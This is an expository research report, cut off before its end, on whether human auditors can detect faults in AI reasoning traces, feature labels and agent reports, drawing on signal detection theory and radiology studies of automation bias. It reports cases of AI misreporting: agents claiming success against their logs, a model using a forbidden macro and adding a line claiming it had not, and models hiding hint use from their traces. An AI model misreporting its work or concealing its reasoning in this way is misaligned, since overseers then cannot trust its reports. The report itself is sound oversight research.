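# How much machine-generated explanation human auditors can meaningfully review

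## What auditors are given to read and how their accuracy is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce a great deal of text about their own workings. A model may write out its reasoning before it answers. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, usually ends a job by reporting what it did. Researchers also use one model to write descriptions of what goes on inside another. Here, "internal explanation" means any machine-written text or label presented as explaining how an AI system reached an output or what a part of it does. An auditor is a person who reads these explanations to find errors, omissions or evidence of misconduct.

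People review what AI systems write at several points in a system's life. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists three in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*: audits for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. Models write far more than anyone can read, so it matters how much one auditor can check while still catching problems. That amount depends on the kind of text the auditor is given, and measuring it requires an accuracy score that an auditor can't raise by flagging everything.

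### Four kinds of internal explanation

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, collected traces from models that were looking for security holes in code. In one trace, the model wrote that null characters (the zero bytes that mark the end of a string in C) would make a program underestimate the memory it needed, letting an attacker overflow that memory. The analysis sounds competent but is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the measured length matches what is copied. A jury of three OpenAI models that had the reference answer accepted the analysis unanimously, while two human assessments rejected it.

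Some providers release a summary instead of the raw trace, so auditors do not always see the original. Li and colleagues warn that summarizing can remove the hedging and backtracking a reader needs to judge confidence, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was in the original.

Labels for a network's internal features are far shorter. At each step a network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks these into separate features that each respond to a particular kind of content. A typical label is "ends in 91", for a feature that responds to numbers with that ending. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Gemini model receives text snippets, grouped by how strongly the feature responded to them and with the most responsive words marked, and writes a label of 20 words or fewer. The same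 model then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature responded to each of 50 documents. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual responses, so an auditor who relies on the score is relying on the model's evaluation of its own label.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used a language model to describe individual neurons, and later pipelines build on their method. One of these, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelled 540 features and scored the labels for about $50. Scoring cost $45 of that, nine times as much as writing the labels. Researchers now commonly start from public directories of labels, although *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) still describes the labels' reliability as an open concern.

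Newer tools write whole paragraphs about a single activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and a second copy to turn the text back into an activation. The training rewards the copies for closely reconstructing the original activation. It doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, but the readings can still be informative. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the reading at the line break mentioned "rabbit", a rhyme the model had not yet written. The researchers changed the rabbit references in the reading to mouse ones, converted the difference into numbers and fed it to the model. The rhyme changed too about half the time.

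The rabbit reading also contained a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, gives the jacket as an example of invented detail and notes that the tool writes hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. Auditors of this material have to work out which sentences to ignore, which code reviewers and radiologists seldom have to do.

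The remaining kind is an agent's account of its own work, which an auditor can often compare with a log of the commands it ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the agent had run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two benchmark tasks had scored zero in every round, but its records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that auditors should spend more time checking claims of success than admissions of failure.

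Omission is harder to judge, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. Neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so an auditor can't use heavy omission to identify the sessions that will. Outright misreporting is also common enough to matter. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour.

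### Correct, faithful, or evidence of misconduct

The question "Is there anything wrong with this explanation?" can mean at least three things, and a case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how they differ. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

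The answer is arithmetically correct, but it may not be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. A user would assume that 491 was the tool's result, but readings of the model's activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that figure. A separate analysis of its features supported this, finding that an "ends in 91" feature won out over an "ends in 92" one. Misreporting the result deliberately would also be misconduct, because the model's instructions told it to report results accurately. The readings did mention deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore took these mentions as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, and saw no plan to deceive.

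There are other cases in which one of the three properties is present without another. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even though nothing in the set-up gave the model a reason to hide anything. An auditor who checks only the answer will miss the invalid reasoning. A trace can also reflect what the model computed and still be bad analysis. Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful when the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps to cause the output. They tested for this by suppressing the component of the activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random components, which is borderline evidence that the written step had some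 connection with the computation. Any such connection did not make the analyses correct or help the AI jury judge them.

Detecting a behaviour does not show that an explanation is faithful either. In a second experiment by the same group, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism inside the model failed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that even a readable and faithful trace helps monitoring only if the monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

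Each question also requires different evidence. An expert can often judge correctness from the text and the problem. Judging faithfulness requires comparing the text with the model's computation, so the text alone is not enough. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reviews research that found models' explanations of themselves, including traces, to be unreliable descriptions of their behaviour. To identify misconduct, the auditor needs the rules and preferably the log. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to avoid macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. Readings of its activations suggested an attempt to mislead a grader, but its written output contained none of that reasoning. An auditor could not have found the motive by reading the trace, though a glance at the script would have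 revealed the macro. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier recommendation to tie an agent's status reports to its commands and file changes, made for much the same reason.

### Review as a detection task

Once an auditor has decided what counts as a fault, there are four possible outcomes, because each item is either faulty or sound and the auditor either flags it or passes it.

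| | Auditor flags the item | Auditor passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the auditor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the auditor flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty.

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, supplies the rest. The idea is that every item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

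d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is discriminability, or how far apart faulty and sound items lie in the reviewer's mind. Zero means that the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The second, c, locates the criterion. A positive value means a reviewer who wants a lot of evidence before flagging, a negative one a reviewer who flags readily. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", while psychologists often use the same word for d′.)

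An audit team will also want to know how many of its flags are worth following up. With prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F,

share of flags that are correct = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Take two imaginary reviewers who each read the same 1,000 explanations, 100 of them faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% |
| d′ | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 − (−2) = 2 |
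| c | −½(1 − 1) = 0 | −½(0 − 2) = 1 |
| Faults caught, of 100 | 84 | 50 |
| Sound items flagged, of 900 | 143 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 37% | 71% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 84% | 93% |

The two reviewers are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, but B requires more evidence before flagging a fault. B scores higher on overall accuracy despite missing half the faults, so percentage correct is a poor way to grade auditors. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the same problem in memory research, where percentage correct can rank one person above another whose memory is just as good. Which reviewer an audit should prefer depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a wasted investigation.

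The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many explanations are faulty. If only 10 of the 1,000 are faulty, and both reviewers catch faults and raise false alarms at the same rates as before, that share drops from 37% to about 5% for A and from 71% to about 18% for B. About 19 of every 20 explanations that A sends for investigation are then sound.

Across three models, the AI jury that accepted the null-character argument labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues gave it a stricter rubric, which required quoted code as evidence for every precondition of a vulnerability, it labelled almost nothing correct. They did not report d′, but this looks more like a change of criterion than better judgement.

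A falling hit rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose reviewer A's hit rate falls from 84% to 69% over an afternoon. A may have become more reluctant to flag, with d′ still at 2 and c up from 0 to 0.5, in which case the false alarm rate falls from 16% to 7%. Or A may have become less able to tell bad items from good ones, with c still at 0 and d′ down from 2 to 1, in which case the false alarm rate rises to 31%. The false alarm rate is therefore needed to tell which change occurred. The cause matters because a rest might help a tired reviewer but do little for one who has stopped expecting to find anything. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when factory inspectors catch fewer defects as a shift goes on, the usual cause is a change in their readiness to flag, and that remedies aimed at one cause fail when the other is to blame.

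Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that if a reviewer raises almost no false alarms to begin with, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so growing caution can't be distinguished from a declining ability to tell faults from non-faults. This applies to auditors who rarely flag anything. Small samples cause a related problem because they can produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The most common correction counts 20 faults caught out of 20 as 19.5.

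The formulas also assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound items. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. It is probably doubtful for internal explanations too, because their faults range from a fabricated test result to a subtle slip about how C handles strings. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion, and flag-or-pass decisions cannot reveal this. Asking auditors to rate their suspicion on a scale of, say, one to six can reveal it, because each point on the scale acts as a separate criterion.

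All of these measures require a set of items already known to be sound or faulty, and the set must include both kinds. If every explanation in the test is faulty, an auditor who flags every page without reading it scores 100%. An ordinary audit produces a list of flagged items to investigate, but no count of the faults the auditor missed.

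## How well people find faults in a single explanation

Auditors should do their best work when they are rested, have no deadline and read only one explanation. Several research teams have tested people in roughly these conditions, using explanations with known faults, usually ones the researchers had planted. The results vary widely. Readers caught nearly every error planted in solutions of about four steps. They noticed a missing step in a moral argument about 40% of the time. When asked which sentences had influenced a model's next sentence, they did little better than chance.

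### Short chains with one planted error

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. Fifty people read solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. The solutions averaged just under four steps, and some contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. When the solutions were presented as plain step-by-step chains, readers identified the exact faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of sound chains. These rates imply a d′ of at least 3.1. The figure is a minimum because identifying the faulty step is harder than noticing that a chain contains an error.

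These scores may overstate how well the readers find faults. Each person saw the same problem solved in six formats, some with an error and some without, so differences between versions could reveal the error. The sample was also tiny. The percentages are consistent with readers flagging 21 of 22 faulty chains and 2 of 26 sound ones, and one more miss plus one more false alarm would lower d′ to about 2.5.

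Readers did worse with the other formats. When the solution opened with a plan and then carried it out, they located 57% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19% of the error-free versions. More people preferred this format overall than any other, so asking reviewers what they like is a poor way for an audit team to choose a display.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates each check ten solutions to grade-school word problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and there were nine types of error, from a wrong unit to a missing step. Students reading plain text spent about a minute on each solution, judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and located the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With a clickable graph of the same reasoning, these rates rose to 85.6% and 85.2%.

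However, nine of every ten solutions were faulty, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90% and beaten the average in every group. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment also gives little information about false alarms, and part of the graph's advantage could come from students being more willing to call a solution incorrect. The improvement in locating errors is better evidence, because a student can't find the wrong step just by calling more solutions incorrect. Even so, adults with no time limit, reading plain-text mathematics meant for children, failed to locate about a third of the errors.

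### Missing steps

Unlike a false statement, a skipped step leaves nothing on the page for a reader to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with 800 US crowd workers. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that verdict. The researchers started with reasoning chains they had checked for errors, then edited some to remove a necessary step, contradict an earlier one or add an invented detail. Workers had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

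| Reasoning chain | Share of workers who flagged an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – |
| Necessary step omitted | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 1.4 |

Each d′ is the z-score of the flag rate for faulty chains minus the z-score of the flag rate for sound chains. For omissions, z(39.4%) − z(15.5%) = −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75. Given one sound and one faulty chain side by side, a reader with a d′ of 0.75 would pick the faulty one about 70% of the time, and a reader with a d′ of 1.5 about 86% of the time. If each row represents 200 workers, the omission d′ could be between about 0.5 and 1.0 from sampling error alone.

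Each worker judged a single chain, so these values describe the crowd, and the data contain no individual hit rates. Pooling people with different thresholds usually produces a lower d′ than a typical member of the group has. Crowd workers also have less training than professional auditors and less at stake. Because the subject matter is moral, the only answer key is the labels the benchmark's annotators agreed on. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have thought a missing premise was too obvious to state. A missing test in an agent's report would be harder to excuse, so 0.75, a rough figure for an untrained reader, may be too pessimistic for technical material.

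Some workers seem to have taken a verdict they disagreed with as a sign of bad reasoning. They flagged 4% of clean chains when the verdict matched the benchmark's label and 27% when it didn't. For omissions, d′ was about 1.3 with a matching verdict and 0.6 with a mismatched one. The 4% probably represents about four people, so the 1.3 is uncertain, but the rise in false alarms is large.

Workers also flagged chains at different rates depending on the wording: 50.4% in hedged language, 47.0% in neutral language and 40.5% when the chain used confident phrases such as "without doubt". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. They describe the figures as averages over the three kinds of error, but the three figures average 46%, compared with 58% for the faulty chains in the table, so they presumably include sound chains too. A confident tone may therefore have made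 workers less willing to flag any chain, without making them worse at telling sound chains from faulty ones. The drop was largest for omissions, so it did make workers miss some faults.

AI models also miss omissions. Six models that handle both images and text, given the same question as the workers, caught 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a repeat with five attempts per chain, a model found every contradiction on every attempt but found only 42% of the omissions at least once.

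The wording of the instructions strongly affected how well a model judge found omissions. With the generic question, it caught 31% of omissions and flagged 20% of clean chains, a d′ of about 0.35. Adding definitions of the three error types raised its hit rate on omissions to 79% with no extra false alarms, and d′ to about 1.6. A prompt to look for missing premises raised the hit rate to 90%, but the judge then flagged half of the clean chains and d′ fell to 1.3. The definitions made the judge better at telling flawed chains from clean ones, while the prompt to look for missing premises mostly made it readier to flag any chain. The crowd workers were not given the definitions. A checklist might help people in the same way, but Park and colleagues did not test one.

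### Problems the reader cannot solve

Auditors will often review work they could not have done themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) simulated this by asking high-school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, another also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, and three others saw other kinds of explanation.

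| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures are somewhat more favourable to the full trace. Its d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones (counting a rejected wrong answer as a hit), is about as high as for the format they recommend, arguments for and against. But the full trace improved on no explanation only because people accepted more right answers. They rejected 46% of the wrong ones, the same as with no explanation. That rate is the one that matters to an auditor looking for faults, and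 the arguments for and against raised it only to 53%. Each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Subject knowledge seems to have mattered more than the explanation. People who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly when they saw only the AI's answer. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 59% correctly with the full trace. Feeling that they understood was also a poor guide to whether people were right. People who found a trace helpful judged 56% of those cases correctly, compared with 67% for people who found it unhelpful.

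### Long traces and expert readers

In practice, the traces auditors review are far longer than seven steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to work through a trace containing errors and describe their difficulties. Several complained that traces were too long and repetitive to hold in mind. Four could not connect premises to conclusions where the model had branched off or gone back to correct itself. Participants also had little to check claims against, so they relied on web searches and their own knowledge.

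Self-correction makes it harder to decide what counts as a fault. If a model makes a mistake in one sentence and corrects it thirty sentences later, the trace contains a false statement that doesn't make the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues counted such mistakes as errors when they labelled 13 traces, which contained 2,030 sentences, 1,171 of them with a checkable claim. An audit team would have to decide whether to count corrected mistakes before it could score its auditors.

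The same group built ReasonDiag, a tool that does a first pass for the reader. It splits a trace into sentences, identifies which sentences depend on others, looks up factual claims online, and translates logical steps into formulas that a solver program can check. The tool caught 80% of the labelled errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct, which leaves the reader to dismiss about seven in every ten. GPT-5 with a standard error-checking prompt caught 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues deliberately favoured catching errors over avoiding false alarms because they reasoned that a person can dismiss a bad flag more easily than search a whole trace for a missed error.

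Sixteen people then tried the tool on two traces. One participant, a mathematics student, followed a wrong answer back through 97 steps to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit but not reduced it. Another found a baseball statistic that the model had first recalled with "I'm not sure" and later treated as settled without checking it. The group rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors these users found, or how many they would have found without the tool.

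High ratings don't guarantee better fault detection. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the step-by-step record of an agent operating a computer missed small errors with serious consequences. With a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. Everyday review is probably less thorough than review in an experiment. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers described overseeing agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb.

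Specialists may do better than students and crowd workers, but there is little direct evidence on how many planted faults they would find in a long trace. The closest comes from *IMProofBench* (2025), which had human graders assess AI-written proofs for research-level mathematics problems. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether a proof contained incorrect logic. Agreement is not accuracy, though one can give a rough idea of the other. If both graders are right with probability a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

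a² + (1 − a)²

Setting the agreement rate to 66.7% gives a grader accuracy, a, of about 79%. Graders who tend to make the same mistakes would agree more often than this formula allows, so their true accuracy would be lower. Some of the disagreements arose because a grader with expertise in the general field did not know of a theorem the model relied on, and marked a valid solution as wrong.

Short feature labels are easier to use. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read machine-written labels for features inside a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms, which makes d′ about 2.7 after the usual correction for a rate of zero. The test was favourable because the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best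 interpretability scores, and because averaging five people's predictions cancels out individual mistakes. It also measured how well experts use good labels, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a bad one.

### Which sentences the model relied on

An auditor may want to know why a model did something, as well as whether its reasoning is correct. This requires knowing which parts of the text influenced what came next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify those parts.

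They began with traces from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, for 15 grade-school arithmetic problems, and split each trace into sentences. To find out what a target sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. They had switched off the randomness in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. In symbols, a target sentence t depends on an earlier sentence c if

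M(q, all sentences before t) ≠ M(q, all sentences before t except c)

where q is the problem, M is the next sentence that the model writes, and ≠ means "differs in meaning from". A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or below as a dependency and 8 or above as none, and left out the borderline cases. They checked 200 of these ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

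Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw the trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and chose the one whose removal would change the target. Exactly one of the four was correct. They could even see how the changed target would begin.

The 80 participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The margin of error is about two points either way, so they did only slightly better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.15. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, a higher degree and experience with AI made no detectable difference. People spent a median of 44 seconds on a question, and the time they took did not predict whether they got it right.

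Combining participants' answers helped a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, which was correct 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). Scores also depended on the model, with 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, so something in the text of those questions led readers to the wrong sentence.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. In a trace calculating how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changes the target. The earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is an obvious choice, but deleting it does not change the target, probably because the model can still read the figure in the problem.

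The test is a little unfair to readers because deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal a dependency when the same information appears elsewhere. A reader who picks the sentence containing the 60 metres may be marked wrong even though the model needed that number. Even when a deletion changes the next sentence, the model may well reach the same answer by another route. Simple arithmetic probably makes both problems worse, because the question already contains most of the facts. Readers might do better on harder problems whose intermediate results appear only once, or worse because the traces are longer. Levy and colleagues expect the gap to persist in other domains but have not tested any.

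Their result still matters for audits, because an auditor who writes that a particular sentence led a model to its conclusion is making a causal claim, and people who read these traces carefully got such claims wrong most of the time. Readers also don't reliably agree with one another. When Lim and colleagues asked readers which step led most directly to the answer, agreement on plain chains was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor could support a causal claim by deleting the sentence and rerunning the model, as Levy and colleagues did, but that requires access to the model as well as its text.

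### What the text leaves out

Some faults leave no sign in the text at all, and no amount of skill or patience will help a reader find them. Suppose that a share v of all faults leave some sign. The reader flags those at hit rate H, and flags explanations whose faults are invisible only as often as sound ones, at false alarm rate F. Then

overall hit rate = vH + (1 − v)F

The crowd workers had a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 15.5% for contradictions. If only half of all faults were visible, their overall hit rate would fall to 42%, and d′ would drop from 1.5 to about 0.8, close to the figure for omissions. Training and better displays might raise H, but they would not help auditors find the invisible faults.

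Nobody has a good estimate of v for current models, and it surely differs between kinds of fault, but measurements of faithfulness show that it is below one. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models given hints to the answer often used them without mentioning them in the trace. Li and colleagues' borderline result from 2026 is hardly more reassuring.

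Omissions add to the problem even when a model isn't concealing anything. When Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models, omissions were the most common fault and the one people were worst at noticing. They reported omissions in 56% to 68% of the chains. But in a smaller check in the same paper, only 23% of chains from one of those models, GPT-5.2, contained any error. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the finding that omissions are the most common fault is more reliable than the reported rate.

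The share of a model's reasoning that auditors can see may also be shrinking. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet, so auditors will have to keep reading traces. But if traces show less of the reasoning, a trace without faults will be weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

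## How machine advice pulls reviewers into agreement

An internal explanation usually includes a conclusion, such as that the code is safe or that the tests pass. The auditor may also see a verdict from another model that has already screened the text. Both act as advice, and people who get advice from a machine tend to accept it and check less than they otherwise would, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, but much of the best evidence now comes from radiology, where a biopsy or years of follow-up can establish the correct diagnosis.

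### From suggestion to agreement

The bias starts with the order in which reviewers see the machine's advice and the evidence. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). When they had AI assistance, they had to look at the software's marks before the original images. A radiologist who works this way begins with a list of places to check and gives the rest of the scan whatever attention is left.

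In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had not marked, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second, compared with 0.47 when they read without AI. The difference is small, but readers also found far fewer of those cancers with the AI.

Agreeing with machine advice also takes little time. In the aneurysm study, average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136 with the software, although some of that reduction is useful. According to research described in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, people spend nearly all their effort confirming good output when the AI is seldom wrong, and the pay needed to keep their checking consistent rises sharply.

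Disagreeing with machine advice takes more work than accepting it. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding they doubted, because of the legal risk. Another said that positive AI findings unsettle referring doctors, so a radiologist who disagrees has to justify the disagreement. An auditor reviewing an agent's account of a finished task is in much the same position, since auditors must give a reason for rejecting an account but usually not for passing it.

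### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

A reviewer can accept a false suggestion from the machine or overlook something the machine did not mention. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission. An auditor who believes an agent's false claim that a test passed makes an error of commission, and one who misses a deleted test that the agent's report leaves out makes an error of omission.

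Taib and colleagues had readers with a median of 14 years' experience judge 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases in which it had marked something harmless. With AI, the readers' median hit rate on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%, but they correctly cleared 39% of the falsely marked cases, up from 21%.

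When using the AI, readers missed more of the cancers it left unmarked, but the study detected no harm from its false marks. However, the readers always did the unaided round first, and they flagged less often in both groups of cases in the second round. Some of the missed cancers may therefore reflect a general reluctance to flag in that round. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the study used one company's software and that its readers had little experience of working with AI.

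### Wrong suggestions and experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

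| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost indistinguishable when the advice was right, so a hospital that watched its radiologists only on those cases could not have told which of them could resist a bad suggestion. Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow suggestions that overstated the danger.

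The gap between the columns combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad, and the two can't be separated because every reading came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score to compare with. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the ratings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

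The high error rate matters a great deal for overall accuracy. If a share e of suggestions is wrong,

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

For the very experienced group, this gives 71% when 30% of suggestions are wrong and 81% when only 3% are, assuming readers respond to right and wrong suggestions as before. The second figure could reasonably reassure a screening clinic, but not an auditor, because an audit exists to find the wrong cases. Rarer errors might also make people more trusting, in which case the right-hand column of the table would be too optimistic for a reliable system.

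Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, read 20 scans with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans contained a false AI finding. The inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of those false findings without the software, but in only 7 with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 ratings both times.

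Three readers are too few to show that long experience makes people immune, and so small a group could have missed a modest effect. Still, the contrast with Dratsch's veterans is large, and the task may explain some of it. A specialist can inspect a marked spot on an artery and recognize, say, a harmless loop in the vessel. A suggested BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole picture, and neighbouring ratings can both look defensible.

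The software also helped the beginners find aneurysms. They found 69% on their own and all of them with its marks, but the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. It makes sense for unskilled reviewers to follow advice that is mostly good. But Kim and colleagues chose the scans based on the software's true and false findings, so their study provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses.

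Reviewers can also be pulled toward advice they believe comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice hurt physicians' accuracy about as much when it was labeled as coming from a human expert as when the same advice was labeled as coming from an AI. In another trial he reviews, 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

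### Advice with written reasons

Radiology software mostly gives marks and scores, whereas internal explanations are prose. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest large experiment on prose. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for improving health equity, submitted to a competition for social projects, and made 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, either alone or with written reasons.

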